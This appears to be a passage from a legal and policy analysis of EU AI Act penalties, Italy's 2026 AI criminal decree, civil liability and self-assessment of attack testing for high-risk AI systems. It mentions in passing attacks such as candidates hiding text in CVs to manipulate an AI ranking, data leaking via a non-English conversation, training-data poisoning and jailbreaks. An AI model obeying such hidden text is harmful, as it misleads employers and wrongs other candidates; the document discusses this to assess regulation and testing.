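A provider that breaches its obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 15, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, and the 2026 amendment extends this to small mid-caps. If the recruitment company has a turnover of €4 million, its maximum fine is €120,000, about twice what its first full test cost. An authority can also order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market, which would hurt such a company more.

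The amendment also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable at the same level, including failure to have a written agreement between provider and supplier. A small company that asks a large model supplier for refusal results by language can now point out that the supplier can also be fined if there is no agreement. The amendment doesn't settle what the agreement must contain.

The AI Office has extra powers to fine an operator under its supervision for breaching any applicable provision of the Act and to recover its enforcement costs. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover to make a company submit to an inspection or carry out an order. A company can end the proceedings by offering commitments that the Office makes binding, such as testing in certain languages every six months.

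Member states may go further in their own law, and Italy has. Mondaq reports that an Italian decree, published on 15 September 2026 and in force since 30 September, makes it a crime to omit required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems if this endangers life or safety. Decode39 places the offence in Article 12 of the decree. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the new Article 437-bis of the criminal code covers people who design, train, produce, sell or professionally use such systems, and the offence requires intent or gross negligence. Companies can also be liable. noze, an Italian technology company that relied on early accounts of the drafts, reports prison terms of one to five years for omitted safeguards and two to eight where public safety or state security is in danger, though the published terms may differ.

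This offence poses little risk to the recruitment company, because a manipulated ranking doesn't endanger anybody's life. The risk is greater for the maker of an assistant that helps run a water supply, and for the person who signed its test reports. The offence came into force more than a year before the European duties apply, so it isn't obvious which safeguards the law "requires" in the meantime.

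The decree also punishes unlawful alteration of a high-risk system that creates a similar danger. Poisoning the system's training data would easily qualify. A jailbreak is a more doubtful case, since it changes the system's output but not the system itself. Article 15(5) avoids this problem by listing "use, outputs or performance" separately.

Civil claims may matter more to ordinary providers. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* explains that Italy's enabling law told the government to address evidence in AI lawsuits because injured people know much less about a system than its supplier does. noze's *AI*, written before the decree was published, says that a claimant can get access to the technical documentation, and that the court presumes a breach of the AI Act caused the damage if the damage stems from that breach. If the final text says this, a candidate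 whose data leaked through a Turkish conversation could request the documentation and find that nobody tested Turkish. The provider would then have to use the same documentation to rebut the presumption.

### The dispute over self-assessment

The legislators limited outside assessment of Annex III systems "at least in an initial phase", which can leave a provider as the only one to check its own attack tests. Recital 125 explains that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, whereas Annex III systems carry a different kind of risk. In practice, requiring a notified body for every recruitment tool and benefits system would probably create a long queue, and small companies would have to pay for the audit on top of the tests. A provider also knows its system better than an outside assessor does.

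The objection to providers testing their own systems is that they choose the attacks, languages, limits and judge, and have a financial interest in the outcome. The civil society groups that wrote to the Commission about model makers made a similar complaint about companies' own declarations. Later supervision is supposed to make up for this, but it relies partly on complaints, and many people harmed by an attack never learn of it. For example, a job candidate who drops from third to fifth place because two rivals hid text in their CVs is told only that they were rejected.

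Fines alone are unlikely to persuade a small company to test. If testing costs €57,000 and the maximum fine is €120,000, a company weighing only those two figures would test only if it saw almost an even chance of being caught and fined the maximum. Lost customers, a forced withdrawal and perhaps damages add to the case for testing, but the calculation still depends heavily on how often authorities open cases without a complaint.

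A notified body would assess the system at one moment, but both the model and the attacks change afterwards. Buyers can also trust a certificate more than they should, especially when the certifier had no speakers of the relevant languages.

Article 43(6) lets the Commission change the arrangement without a new law. It can extend the notified-body procedure "or parts thereof" to the other Annex III systems, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. Since it can extend just part of the procedure, the Commission could leave most of the file to the provider and require an outsider to run a modest set of fresh attacks in the users' languages. The example of the inspector's 50 prompts suggests that this would take a few days per language, and it would cover the one thing a provider can't credibly do for itself, which is to try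 attacks it didn't think of.
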